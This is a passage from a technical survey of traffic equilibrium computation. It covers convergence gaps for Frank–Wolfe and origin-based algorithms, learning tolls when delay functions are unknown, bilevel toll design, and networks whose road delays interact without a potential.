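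Within each set, the method moves traffic from slower to quicker alternatives. For two separate routes, it applies Newton's method to Φ, moving an amount equal to the difference in their travel times divided by the sum of their slopes. If the slower route carries less than that, all of its traffic moves.

The same rule solves the three-road example in two moves. Road 3 takes 1 hour and road 1 takes 0.4, and their slopes are 0 and 1, so the rule would move 0.6 units from road 3 to road 1. Road 3 carries only 0.2, so all of it moves, and road 1 then carries 0.6. Roads 1 and 2 now differ by 0.2 hours, and their slopes sum to 2, so 0.1 units move from road 1 to road 2. Both roads then carry 0.5, which is the equilibrium.

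On a real network many such shifts happen at once and can overshoot. The method therefore tries the full shift, then a half, a quarter and so on, until the drivers who move would save time in total at the new delays. This total saving is the rate at which Φ is still falling at the new point, so the test ensures that the step has not passed the minimum. The method scales the shifts before it applies the limit on each route, so it can empty a bad route completely even when it takes a small step.

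In the New Jersey table, origin-based assignment took between half an hour and about two and a half hours to gain each further digit of precision, so its advantage over Frank–Wolfe grows with the precision required. Frank–Wolfe was faster for a rough solution, and the two methods took about the same time to reach a gap of 0.1%.

### Twelve networks

A relative gap of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ has become a common default in traffic software, largely because of the New Jersey study. Patil and colleagues tested the rule on twelve networks, from Sioux Falls with 76 roads to Philadelphia with 40,003. They solved each network to gaps of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻⁸, and compared the results with a solution with a gap of 10⁻¹².

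They used TAPAS, a method that Bar-Gera published in 2010. It looks for pairs of alternative stretches of road between the same two junctions and shifts traffic from the slower stretch to the quicker one, for many origins at a time. When TAPAS overshot a target gap, they continued from an earlier solution with Frank–Wolfe, which improves so slowly that it rarely overshoots.

| Quantity | Relative gap needed | Accuracy reached |
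|---|---|---|
| Total travel time and total distance driven | 10⁻⁴ | within 1% on small and medium networks, 2% on large ones |
| Traffic on each road | 10⁻⁵ | 99% of roads within 1% |
| Traffic on each route, and which routes carry traffic | 10⁻⁶ | about 98% of routes within 1% |

Patil and colleagues report that a gap of 10⁻⁴ is enough for motorways in the Philadelphia region, but that ordinary roads need 10⁻⁵, which is ten times stricter than the New Jersey requirement.

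Equilibrium route flows are not unique, so the last row needs a rule for choosing among them. Patil and colleagues use the *most likely* route flows, which have the greatest entropy among those that produce the equilibrium traffic on every road. In the earlier example of two copies of a two-road network joined end to end, a third of the traffic takes road 2 in each copy. In the most likely flow, a ninth of the traffic takes road 2 both times, as if drivers chose independently in each copy.

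The results were nearly the same with Algorithm B, the bush-based method described earlier, and with two groups of drivers who valued their time differently. Patil and colleagues also tried a design problem, choosing which roads to widen within a budget to minimise total travel time, which requires solving many equilibria. Solving each to 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸ made the final plan less than 2% worse and cut the computing time by 40 to 60%.

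These results concern the accuracy of one scenario at a time. Patil and colleagues did not test how small the gap must be before the ranking of several projects stops changing, and they offer no theory to explain the order in which the quantities settle.

### Why totals settle before flows

The bounds from the earlier cases account for part of that order. Li, Chen and Jin's bound on the error in the total delay is about ψ√G, where ψ² is the sum over all roads of slope times traffic squared. If every road follows the fourth-power formula, a road's slope times its traffic is four times the time each driver on it loses to congestion, so ψ² is four times the total time lost to congestion.

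In the Delaware Valley model, the average trip takes 23.4 minutes and would take 17.8 on empty roads. All drivers together spend 4.33 million hours a day on the road, and congestion accounts for about 1.03 million of these. At a relative gap of 0.01%, G is 338 hours. The total delay is then wrong by at most about √(4 · 1,030,000 · 338), or 37,000 hours, which is 0.9% of the 4.33 million.

For the flows, the argument of the previous section shows that the sum of b·g_e³·(g_e − f̂_e)² over all roads is at most G. Each term is the time lost to congestion on the road multiplied by the square of the relative error in its traffic. The average squared relative error, weighted by congestion, is therefore at most 338 divided by 1.03 million, so a typical congested road is within about 1.8% of its equilibrium traffic. This bound is twice the one for the total and close to the errors that Boyce and colleagues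 found.

The guarantee is much weaker for any single road. Suppose 50,000 vehicles a day each lose half a minute on a road, or 417 hours in all. If the network's entire gap were on this road, its traffic could be off by √(338/417), or 90%. Guaranteeing 1% accuracy on this road would require a relative gap of about 10⁻⁸. In practice, roads reach this accuracy at much larger gaps because the gap is spread over tens of thousands of them. The bound is very weak for uncongested roads, where delay barely changes with traffic.

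Route flows come last because Φ does not determine them. Which routes carry traffic also depends on exact ties, since at equilibrium a route that is even a thousandth of a second slower than the fastest carries nobody. The Philadelphia solution uses more than 300 million routes, most with very little traffic, and a small change on one road changes the flow on many of these routes.

The theory does not explain why the total distance driven settles as early as the total time. If two routes take the same time but differ in length, moving drivers between them changes the total distance but barely changes the gap. The distance probably settles early because errors on different roads cancel out.

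*A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence* (2023) compares Algorithm B with gradient projection, which moves traffic from slower routes to the quickest one. Its figures can be used to test the square-root relation between gap and error. In one comparison, Algorithm B's error in total travel time was 2.97% at a gap of 10⁻³, 1.01% at 10⁻⁴, 0.53% at 10⁻⁵, 0.29% at 10⁻⁶, 0.12% at 10⁻⁷ and 0.02% at 10⁻⁸. The error shrinks by a factor of about 150 as the gap shrinks by a factor of 100,000, whereas a square-root relation would give a factor of about 316.

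With fourth-power delays, however, the bound limits the relative error to about 2√r at a relative gap of r, or 0.06% at 10⁻⁷. The reported error is twice that. Steeper delay functions could explain the difference, and so could tolls, which affect route choice but are not part of the travel time.

### Faster algorithms

Conjugate Frank–Wolfe keeps the low memory use of the original method and chooses a better target. Its target mixes the previous target with the new flow that puts all traffic on the quickest routes. It picks the mixture that makes the new direction d conjugate to the old direction c, meaning that the sum of slope · c_e · d_e over all roads is zero. The new step then does not undo the progress of the last one, at least while the slopes stay about the same.

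In the three-road example, the first step is the same as before and leaves 0.538, 0.308 and 0.154 on the three roads. The old target put everyone on road 1. Road 2 is now the quickest, so the new target puts everyone there. The conjugate mixture is 60% of the old target and 40% of the new one. The line search takes the full step to this mixture, so road 3 is empty after two steps. The third step shifts 0.1 units from road 1 to road 2 and reaches the equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues warn that such exact results depend on linear delays, whose slopes are constant. A variant called biconjugate Frank–Wolfe makes each direction conjugate to the previous two and converges even faster.

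Most of the computation in each step goes into searching for the quickest routes from every origin. Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii (2025), in *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment*, search from only a random sample of origins, for example a tenth of them, and leave the traffic from the others unchanged. This takes more memory, because the program must store the traffic from each origin separately. In their tests on large networks such as Philadelphia, the equilibrium gap was nearly ten times smaller than with ordinary Frank–Wolfe for the same amount of computing. The advantage was smaller on small networks. The proven bound on the number of steps is still of order 1/ε for a potential gap of ε, so each further digit of precision multiplies the bound by ten.

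Rounding errors limit how precisely an equilibrium can be computed. In *Numerical Stability of Path-based Algorithms For Traffic Assignment*, Perederieieva, Ehrgott and colleagues (2016) pushed four route-based methods towards relative gaps of 10⁻¹⁴. Near the solution, the routes in use take almost the same time, so subtracting one time from another leaves mostly rounding error. For example, a computer that subtracts 3.141592653585682 from 3.141592653589793 gets only about four correct digits. One of the four methods, projected gradient, moves traffic from routes slower than the average to routes quicker than it. Rounding error kept its straightforward form from reaching high precision, so they propose a corrected version. They mention that such precise solutions can be used to compare road schemes and to work out where the traffic on a chosen road comes from and goes to.

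### Timings in 2026

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report some of the newest timings on large networks in *Compressed Traffic Assignment with the Augmented Lagrangian Method*. They minimise Φ over the traffic on a fixed list of routes, using one core of an Apple M1 Pro. The list has about 880,000 routes for the Chicago region and 1.85 million for Philadelphia, not counting pairs with only one route.

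Many of these routes carry little traffic, so Zhou and colleagues use an earlier solution to divide them into major and minor ones. They optimise the traffic on each major route separately. The minor routes keep their earlier traffic, apart from adjustments along 20 directions chosen from the pattern of roads that these routes share. For Chicago, 20 variables replace the 497,248 for the minor routes, which carry 8% of the traffic in question.

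| Network | All routes separately | Compressed | Potential gap, all routes | Potential gap, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago region | 111 seconds | 66 seconds | 0.102% | 0.007% |
| Philadelphia | 316 seconds | 137 seconds | 0.414% | 0.054% |

The gaps in the table are percentages of the minimum of Φ. The compressed runs are more accurate partly because their fixed minor flows come from an accurate solution of the same problem. The harder test changes the demand and reuses the same division into major and minor routes. Accuracy remained high, and the compressed version took 58 to 77% less time on the original lists of routes. Keeping the minor routes entirely fixed already gave accurate results, so the 20 adjustments matter only in some cases.

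These times are not directly comparable with the 3.4 hours from New Jersey because they leave out the search for routes and the preparation of the compressed problem, and the solutions are less accurate. The equilibrium gap is never smaller than the potential gap, so the compressed Philadelphia solution has a relative gap of at least 0.054%, more than five times the level that Boyce and colleagues recommend. The Chicago solution may or may not meet that level, because a potential gap of 0.007% does not guarantee a similarly small equilibrium gap.

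Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro (2026), in *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment*, extend the model to drivers who differ in how they weigh tolls against time. They show that the equilibrium can still be found by solving a convex problem of finite size, however these preferences are distributed over a bounded range. Their algorithm alternates between solving the problem for a usually small set of routes and searching for the best route at every trade-off between money and time.

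Frank–Wolfe is slow but still common, and *Machine Learning Predictions for Traffic Equilibria in Road Renovation Scheduling* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted method. That study and *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026) both deal with scheduling roadworks, which requires computing an equilibrium for every schedule considered. The 2026 study uses conjugate Frank–Wolfe with a tolerance of 0.01 and a limit on the number of steps. If that tolerance is a relative gap, it is a hundred times looser than the New Jersey rule and ten times looser than the loosest level that Patil and colleagues tested. Schedules that differ by only a few per cent in total travel time could then be ranked in the wrong order.

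## Setting tolls when the delay functions are unknown

Suppose a city's planners want less traffic past its hospital and schools. They have worked out how much traffic each road should carry and can charge tolls, but they do not know the delay functions. They can only post a set of tolls, wait for the traffic to settle and count the cars on each road. Bhaskar and colleagues derived their error bounds to solve this problem. They prove that a polynomial number of such trials, called queries, is enough to find tolls that make the target flow the equilibrium. A query can also be a run of a traffic simulator.

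Let q be the target flow, and let τ_e be the toll on road e, measured in units of time. When the road carries flow x, each driver on it faces a delay plus toll of l_e(x) + τ_e. The tolled network is still a routing game, and its equilibrium minimises Φ(f) + Σ τ_e·f_e.

Tolls can enforce q if no other feasible flow puts at most q_e on every road e. If each road had capacity q_e and a constant delay of l_e(q_e), q would be the only feasible flow and would therefore minimise total delay. The tolls are the multipliers of the capacity constraints, which were waiting times in stable dynamics. With a single origin-destination pair, every acyclic flow meets the condition.

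### Two roads and a binary search

One unit of traffic travels on two roads with delays 2x and 1 + y, where x and y are the amounts on each road, and the target is an even split. With a toll τ on road 1, the equilibrium satisfies 2x + τ = 1 + (1 − x), so road 1 carries (2 − τ)/3. A toll of 0.5 gives the even split.

The planners do not know this formula, but they know that a higher toll on road 1 never attracts more traffic to it. Suppose they have seen too much traffic on road 1 with no toll and too little with a toll of 1.6. They try 0.8 and count 0.4 on road 1, which is too little. A toll of 0.4 then gives 0.533, which is too much, a toll of 0.6 gives 0.467, which is too little, and a toll of 0.5 gives the target of 0.5. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials narrow it about a thousandfold.

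Only the difference between the two tolls affects which road drivers choose, because every driver pays one or the other. The tolls that Kelly's rule gave for these roads, 1 hour and half an hour, therefore produce the same even split.

### Searching for the delays and the tolls together

On a larger network, one toll can shift traffic on many roads, so a wrong flow does not show directly which toll to change. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore search for the delay functions and the tolls at the same time. If every delay is linear, a_e·x + b_e with a_e > 0, then the values of a_e, b_e and τ_e for all m roads form a point in 3m-dimensional space. The search is for a point that combines the true delay coefficients with tolls that enforce q.

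The search uses the ellipsoid method, where the centre of each ellipsoid represents a trial network and trial tolls. The planners post the trial tolls on the real roads and observe a flow g. If g equals q, they are finished. If not, they need a linear inequality that holds for the real point and fails for the trial point. They can always derive one from a pair of routes, but the derivation depends on whether q is an equilibrium of the trial network under the trial tolls.

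*The target is not an equilibrium of the trial network.* Then q sends traffic along some route P although another route Q for the same pair costs less in the trial. In the real network with the right tolls, q is an equilibrium, so P costs at most as much as Q. This gives the inequality

Σ over P of (a_e·q_e + b_e + τ_e) ≤ Σ over Q of (a_e·q_e + b_e + τ_e).

The inequality is linear in the unknowns because the target amounts q_e are known. Suppose the trial has delays x and 1/3 + y and a toll of 0.1 on road 1. At the even split, road 1 costs 0.6 and road 2 costs 0.83, so drivers on road 2 would switch. Requiring road 2 to cost at most as much as road 1 at this split excludes the trial but allows the real delays with a toll of 0.5, where both roads cost 1.5.

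The target is the only equilibrium of the trial network, because the trial delays strictly increase. The observed flow g differs from the target, so it sends traffic along some route P even though another route Q has a lower total of delay and toll in the trial network. Real drivers chose P under the posted tolls, so in the real network the total for P is at most the total for Q. The planners know g and the tolls, so only the delays are unknown in this inequality. For example, suppose the trial network has delays x and y on roads 1 and 2 and no tolls, which would give an even split, but 2/3 of the real traffic takes road 1 and 1/3 takes road 2. With that split, the trial delays would be 2/3 of an hour on road 1 and 1/3 on road 2, and drivers would switch to road 2. Real drivers do not switch, so the real delays satisfy (2/3)·a₁ + b₁ ≤ (1/3)·a₂ + b₂.

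No cut removes the real point. By Theorem 3.2, if all the numbers involved have a bounded number of digits, the method ends after polynomially many cuts, either with posted tolls that produce q or with a proof that no point satisfies all the inequalities, in which case no tolls can enforce q. The planners can add linear restrictions, such as no tolls on certain roads or a limit on any driver's total toll, and the method treats them as further cuts.

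The number of trials is polynomial but can still be impractically large. A network the size of Sioux Falls has 76 roads and so 228 unknowns. Under the ellipsoid method's guarantee, making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction can take about 240,000 trials, or more than 650 years at one trial a day. For general networks, the method is more practical in a simulator than in a real city.

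### Why the delays stay unknown

The search usually ends without finding the real delay functions, and no set of toll experiments could find them. On a network with a single road, everyone uses that road whatever the toll, so the traffic carries no information about the delay. With two roads, the traffic can vary with the toll, but different delay functions can still produce the same traffic. If the delays were x and 2y instead of 2x and 1 + y, the equilibrium would satisfy x + τ = 2(1 − x), and road 1 would again carry (2 − τ)/3 under every toll.

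The planners don't need to find the real delay functions, because they test the tolls on the real roads, and two networks that respond identically to every toll also need the same tolls for any target. For example, trial delays of x and 2y with a toll of 0.5 end the search even though the real delays are different.

Learning the network even in this weaker sense can be infeasible under another kind of control, *Stackelberg routing*, in which an authority directs a fixed share of the traffic and the remaining drivers choose freely. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that checking whether two sets of delay functions give the same equilibrium under every such routing can take exponentially many queries. On series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination, however, m queries are enough to find a routing that produces the target flow. They left open how many queries general networks need.

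### Observations that are only nearly equilibria

When the delays are polynomials, each query returns only an acyclic ε-equilibrium of the tolled network. A simulator can compute such an equilibrium by Lemma 3.4 of Bhaskar and colleagues.

The inequality from the exact case is then no longer valid. An ε-equilibrium may put a few drivers on a very slow route, so traffic on a route P does not prove that P costs no more than the alternatives. But all drivers together lose at most εD, where D is the total demand. If an amount z uses route R, then for every alternative route Q,

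z·(cost of R − cost of Q) ≤ εD.

This is still linear in the coefficients of the polynomials, because the observed amounts g_e and their powers are known numbers.

To bring the traffic on every road within 2δ of the target, Theorem 3.6 sets

ε = δ²/(K·m·k·D),

where k is the number of origin-destination pairs and K is the constant from the conditions on the delay functions. Each round again starts by posting the trial tolls. If q is not an equilibrium of the trial network, the cut is the same as before and does not use the observed flow at all. If q is an equilibrium of the trial network, the planners compute the equilibrium gap that g would have there and compare it with mkεD.

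If the gap is larger than mkεD, there is a cut. Any acyclic flow splits into at most mk routes with traffic, because we can remove routes one at a time, each with as much traffic as possible, and each removal empties at least one road for that route's origin-destination pair. The drivers on at least one of these routes therefore lose more than εD in the trial network. The inequality above rules this out in the real network, so it separates the trial network from the real one.

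The search stops if the gap is at most mkεD. The proof that it has succeeded uses Lemma 3.5 twice. Under that lemma, a flow with equilibrium gap G is within √(KG) of the equilibrium flow on every road.

- In the trial network, q is the equilibrium and g has a gap of at most mkεD. Since K·mkεD = δ², the observed flow g is within δ of q.
- In the real network, g has a gap of at most εD, so g is within δ/√(mk) of the real equilibrium under the posted tolls.

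The real equilibrium is therefore within δ + δ/√(mk) of the target, which is at most 2δ.

On the roads with delays x + x² and 1 + y, a toll of 0.75 produces an even split. Here K is 4, m is 2 and k is 1. With δ = 0.01, each observation must be an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.0000125 hours, and the final error is at most 0.017. On a network the size of Sioux Falls, mk is about 40,000, so ε must be 40,000 times smaller than Lemma 3.5 would require to locate a single equilibrium within δ. A simulator can achieve this with only about five more digits of precision, but real drivers are unlikely to settle that close to equilibrium.

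### Roads without a minimum slope

Both uses of Lemma 3.5 depend on inverse-continuity, which fails if, for example, two roads always take 1 hour each. Suppose the target is an even split between them. If the tolls differ, everyone takes the road with the lower toll. If the tolls are equal, every split is an equilibrium, and the planners may see everyone on road 1. If the trial network is also exactly right, the observed flow and the target are both equilibria of it, so both roads have the same delay plus toll and there is no cut to make. The version for approximate observations would then stop and report success, although half of the traffic is on the wrong road.

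The standard road-traffic formula, a + b·x⁴, is not inverse-continuous either, but the proof can be adapted to it. If every delay has this form and the planners know a positive lower bound β for all the coefficients b, a gap of G places the flow within (G/β)^(1/5) of equilibrium, and the same proof works with ε = β·δ⁵/(mkD). For two roads with β = 1 and δ = 0.01, ε is 5·10⁻¹¹ instead of roughly 10⁻⁵. The number of digits grows only by a constant factor, so the number of queries stays polynomial.

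Constant delays need a different remedy, which tolls can provide. In *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Cui, Fazel and Du (2024) make each toll rise with the traffic on its road, at a rate of at least some small s. If the two constant roads charge sx and sy, the even split is the only equilibrium. Drivers pay the extra amount, so the observed flow is a real equilibrium of the tolled roads, whereas adding a small linear term inside a solver moves the computed equilibrium away from the real one. The extra amount also slightly biases the tolls, which limits how closely the flow can match the one the authority wanted.

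### How many queries are necessary

Bhaskar and colleagues reduce the number of queries to about m, up to logarithmic factors, for series-parallel networks with linear delays and any number of origin-destination pairs. Their method generalises the binary search on two roads. Wherever two parts of the network run side by side, only the difference between their tolls matters, and there are at most m such places. If the observed flow differs from the target, there is some pair of parallel parts where every road in one part has more traffic than intended and no road in the other does. The toll on the overloaded part is too low relative to the other, so the planners halve the range of possible values for that difference. They need to know only whether each road has too much traffic, too little or the right amount.

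For a general network with a single origin-destination pair and linear delays, about m² queries are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. The method works because the flow is a linear function of the tolls as long as the same roads carry traffic. In the two-road example, road 1 carries 0.667 with no toll and 0.567 with a toll of 0.3. The straight line through these two observations reaches 0.5 at a toll of 0.5, so no further search is needed. With m roads, the planners use about m queries to add a small toll to one road at a time and record how all the flows change, then solve a system of linear equations. Most of the m² queries are used beforehand to get some traffic onto every road that the target uses. The planners lower the toll on one empty road at a time until traffic appears, using a binary search that keeps the other roads from emptying.

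Any deterministic method needs at least about m queries in the worst case, even on m parallel roads with linear delays. In the example that proves this, the demand is m and the target is one unit of traffic on each road. The road ranked j takes x/m + 2(j − 1) hours when it carries x units, but the planners do not know the ranking. Without tolls, everyone uses the road ranked first, because it takes one hour with all the traffic on it and the next road would take two hours even when empty. The planners therefore learn the rank of only one road. Bhaskar and colleagues show that, for any sequence of tolls, there is a ranking for which each query reveals the rank of only one more road.

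### When the authority does not know its target

So far the planners knew which flow they wanted. If they want the flow with the smallest total delay, they also have to find that flow, and then it matters that they cannot identify the delays. *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy, 2015) proves with two small networks that observing flows is not enough. The pairs of roads above also show this. With delays 2x and 1 + y, the total delay is smallest at the even split, which needs a toll of 0.5 on road 1. With delays x and 2y, it is smallest when road 1 carries 2/3 of the traffic, which happens without any toll. The two networks respond identically to every toll, so the planners cannot learn which toll is best from any sequence of queries.

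The planners can find the best tolls if each query also returns the total delay. The delays 2x and 1 + y produce the same flow as x and 2y, but without tolls the total delay is 4/3 hours for the first pair and 2/3 for the second. Barman and colleagues treat the total delay as a function of the flow because that function is convex, whereas the total delay as a function of the tolls need not be. A convex function cannot level off after rising, but with the delays 2x and 1 + y, the total delay rises at a rate of 1 as the toll on road 1 approaches 2 hours, then stays constant because the road is empty.

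The algorithm therefore picks a flow, uses Theorem 3.6 to find tolls that approximately enforce it, reads off the total delay, and passes it to an optimisation method that needs only function values. The number of flows it has to test is polynomial, of order N⁷ up to logarithmic factors, where N = mk. For a network the size of Sioux Falls, N⁷ is more than 10³².

Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, independently found the same two-level approach but enforced a given flow in a much simpler way. They raise the toll on every road with more traffic than the target and lower it on every road with less, in proportion to the difference, but never let a toll fall below zero. This is the subgradient method for the dual problem of stable dynamics, with the target in place of the capacity. In the two-road example, changing the toll by 1.5 times the excess traffic gives tolls on road 1 of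 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the error halves each time.

The rule works even for delays that are not polynomial or convex, provided every slope is at least some σ > 0, which is again the inverse-continuity condition. The method needs on the order of m³/(ε⁴σ²) observations to bring the flow within ε of the target, so each further correct digit takes 10,000 times as many. If the observations are exact, a version based on the ellipsoid method needs only a number of observations that grows with the number of correct digits.

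Roth and colleagues also allow for drivers who respond imprecisely. They measure this imprecision by the potential gap ζ of the observed flow in the tolled network, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues use the equilibrium gap. By strong convexity, the observed flow is within √(2ζ/σ) of the exact equilibrium, and the method works for any accuracy coarser than twice that bound.

Cui, Fazel and Du assume that the authority can see the delay on each road as well as the traffic. The ideal toll on a road is its traffic times the slope of its delay, and two nearby equilibria are enough to estimate the slope. For example, if a road takes 1.00 hours with 0.50 units of traffic and 1.02 hours with 0.51, its slope is 2 and the toll at 0.5 is 1 hour. However, a slightly different toll may leave the equilibrium unchanged. The algorithm therefore changes tolls until some unused route has the same total delay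 plus tolls as the used ones, so that the next small change must move traffic.

Cui and colleagues need on the order of βm²/ε observations to get within ε of the smallest total delay, where β measures the smoothness of the delays. They assume that neither the delay nor the ideal toll on any road falls as its traffic increases. A road's delay can be constant, because tolls that rise with traffic make the potential strongly convex.

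### Controls on top of computed equilibria

When the authority knows the delay functions, it can compute the equilibrium for each set of tolls instead of observing it. It then solves a nested optimisation problem, in which the outer problem chooses tolls or capacities and the inner one minimises Φ to find the drivers' response. The inner solution is only approximate, so its error affects the choice of tolls.

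Masiha and colleagues track how this error affects the whole computation. They use Frank–Wolfe as a black box for the inner problem. For the outer problem, they shift all controls slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compute both equilibria, and estimate the slope of the objective from the difference. They assume that delays are strictly increasing and that the potential grows at least quadratically around its minimum, which holds if the slopes of the delay functions have a positive lower bound. The equilibrium flow then changes at most in proportion to the change in the controls. It can still have kinks, as in the two-road example at a toll of 2 hours, where road 1 empties. A method that relies on derivatives of the equilibrium can therefore fail.

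In their bound, the inner error is multiplied by the number of controls and divided by the size of the shift. An example with two roads shows why. At a toll of 0.2, road 1 carries 0.6 of the traffic, and the total delay changes by −0.2 hours per unit of toll, so the authority should raise the toll. If it compares tolls of 0.19 and 0.21, the total delays are 1.282 and 1.278, and their difference divided by 0.02 gives the correct slope. But if each computed flow has a third of a per cent of the traffic on the wrong road, each total is off by about 0.002. With errors in opposite directions, the estimated slope can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0, and at 0 the authority would see no reason to raise the toll. Both flows would still have an equilibrium gap below half a per cent of the drivers' combined time and tolls.

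A larger shift reduces this effect but blurs the kinks. A more accurate inner solution takes much more computation, because the number of Frank–Wolfe steps in Masiha and colleagues' bound grows with the inverse square of the error in the flow. They use 3000 steps for each equilibrium. They prove only that the method approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat on average over nearby controls, which need not be the best choice. On a test network with 82 roads, each outer update was about 23 times faster than with an earlier method that differentiates through all the inner steps, and memory use fell from 10.2 to 0.28 gigabytes.

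One can also avoid the inner solver by writing the equilibrium as constraints of a single optimisation problem. Anjos and Neto (2026) do this in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* to find the tolls that raise the most revenue when the delays are known and either linear or constant. The main constraint forces the equilibrium gap to zero by requiring that the drivers' total cost, including tolls, be at most what it would be if each driver's cost were that of the cheapest route. If the solver accepts a small violation of this constraint, it accepts an equilibrium gap of that size, and the flow can be wrong by the square root of the gap, as in Pigou's network.

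When several equilibria exist, Anjos and Neto assume the one that brings in the most revenue. Suppose a tolled road takes no time and a free road always takes 1 hour. At a toll worth 1 hour, drivers are indifferent between the roads. Under the assumption they all pay, though in reality none of them might. A toll worth 0.99 hours loses 1% of that revenue, but drivers then strictly prefer the tolled road.

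Anjos and Neto tested their formulations on Sioux Falls and a network of eastern Massachusetts with 74 junctions, with a 30-minute limit for each problem. With their main formulation, they found a valid solution to every problem and proved many of these solutions optimal. An earlier formulation by Beck, Labbé and Schmidt solved none of the problems on the larger network. Two faster heuristics came within 1% of the best revenue whenever that was known. The problems were much harder without a legal limit on the tolls.

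Three other papers use the same two-level structure for different purposes. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) presents general software for bilevel problems and tests it on a small network where only the middle link can have a toll. With the minimisation of Φ as the inner problem, the software found a toll of 2.03, which removed almost all traffic from that link and brought the flow very close to the one with the smallest total delay. *A Barrier-Metric First-Order Method for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2026) sets tolls on parallel corridors. Within a two-second time limit, its method completed many updates on large problems, while several methods that are more exact completed only a few. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) replaces tolls with uncertain demand to stress-test a network.

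The inner error can also come from the drivers, as in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, where travellers learn the delays by experience. The tolls are fixed at their ideal values for the flow with the smallest total delay. Suppose one road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and another always takes half an hour. The best toll on the first road is then a quarter of an hour. As the travellers become more patient, the share of traffic on that road approaches 1/4 with the toll and 1/2 without it, and the total delay approaches 7/16 instead of 1/2. The authority does not have to know how patient the travellers are, because the toll does not depend on it.

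## Roads that slow each other down: equilibria without a potential

A driver turning out of a side street must wait for a gap in the traffic on the main road, so the delay on the side street depends on how busy the main road is. Oncoming traffic on a narrow two-way street has a similar effect. In the earlier cases, a road's delay depended only on its own traffic. Here the delay on road e is l_e(f), a function of the traffic f on every road.

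When the delay on one road depends on the traffic on others, the potential may no longer exist. Wardrop's condition stays the same, and it is still equivalent to the variational inequality because that proof holds all delays fixed at their equilibrium values. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, developed the theory for this situation, since junction delays in towns usually depend on the traffic on intersecting streets. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, used variational inequalities to prove that an equilibrium exists, construct an algorithm and estimate its speed.

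### When a potential still exists

The slope of the potential with respect to the traffic on a road is that road's delay. Suppose some function Φ of all the flows has this property. The rate at which the delay on road a rises with the traffic on road b is then a second derivative of Φ. Since the order of differentiation does not matter,

∂l_a/∂x_b = ∂l_b/∂x_a for every two roads a and b.

For Φ to exist, an extra car on b must slow each driver on a by exactly as much as an extra car on a slows each driver on b. Conversely, if smooth delays meet this symmetry condition at all flows, Φ exists. We can compute it by filling the empty network little by little and adding up each bit of traffic times the delay it meets. The symmetry condition ensures that this total does not depend on the order in which the roads fill. Without it, as the lecture slides *Link interactions* point out, the order generally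 matters, so Φ is not well defined.

*A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence* derives symmetric delays from a model of two merging roads. Suppose 900 and 600 vehicles an hour arrive on the two approaches to a merge that can take 1000. The model divides the capacity in proportion to the arrivals, so 600 and 400 vehicles an hour get through. Over a two-hour peak, the average wait is half an hour on both approaches. For arrival rates x₁ and x₂, the average wait is (x₁ + x₂)/1000 − 1 hours once the total exceeds 1000. An extra vehicle on either approach adds the same amount to both waits, so a potential exists, and the waits contribute (x₁ + x₂ − 1000)²/2000 to it.

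If the delays are also monotone, Φ is convex and algorithms can minimise it as before. In most of the paper's tests, the algorithms converged faster with such interactions than without them.

If delays are symmetric but not monotone, an equilibrium need not minimise the potential Φ. Suppose 10 units of traffic choose between two roads with delays of x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ + 2x₁ hours. The even split is an equilibrium, and so are the two flows that put everyone on one road. Φ is 75 at the even split, its maximum, and 50 at the other two equilibria. If one unit moves from road 2 to road 1 at the even split, road 1 takes 14 hours and road 2 takes 16, so more drivers switch to road 1.

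In the lecture *Traffic Network Equilibrium*, Nagurney (2014) does not expect the symmetry condition to hold in most applications. At a give-way junction, for instance, the main road delays the side street far more than the side street delays the main road. Some modellers choose symmetric delays for convenience. In *WardropNet*, Jungel, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to predict the parameters of delay functions from data. They consider only functions that come from a potential, so each forecast solves a convex problem. In realistic scenarios, their forecasts of steady traffic were up to 72% better than those of purely learned models.

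### Three roads in a circle

With two parallel roads and a fixed demand, a potential exists even if the roads slow each other down unequally. Traffic can only move from one road to the other, so the integral of the difference in delay over the flow on one road is a potential. A network without a potential must have at least three routes.

Let one unit of traffic choose among three parallel roads with delays

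x₁ + c·x₂, x₂ + c·x₃ and x₃ + c·x₁, where c ≥ 0.

Traffic on road 2 slows road 1, traffic on road 3 slows road 2, and traffic on road 1 slows road 3. None of these effects is mutual. If each road carries a third of the traffic, each takes (1 + c)/3 hours, so the even split is an equilibrium.

Moving everyone gradually from road 1 to road 2, then to road 3 and back to road 1, shows that there is no potential. During the first move, when road 2 carries s, the delay is s hours on road 2 and 1 − s + cs on road 1. A potential would change at the rate (delay on road 2) − (delay on road 1) = (2 − c)s − 1, which adds up to −c/2 over the whole move. Each of the other two moves would also change it by −c/2. The potential would end 3c/2 lower than it started although the flow is the same, which is impossible unless c = 0.

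### Strong monotonicity

Delays are *strongly monotone* with constant μ > 0 if, for any two feasible flows f and g,

Σ (f_e − g_e)(l_e(f) − l_e(g)) ≥ μ·Σ (f_e − g_e)².

If each road's delay depends only on its own traffic, the delays are strongly monotone with constant μ when every delay is inverse-K-continuous with K = 1/μ. Strong monotonicity extends that condition to networks where the delay on one road also depends on traffic on others.

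For the three roads, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the differences between two feasible flows. The left side is

u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + c·(u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + u₃u₁).

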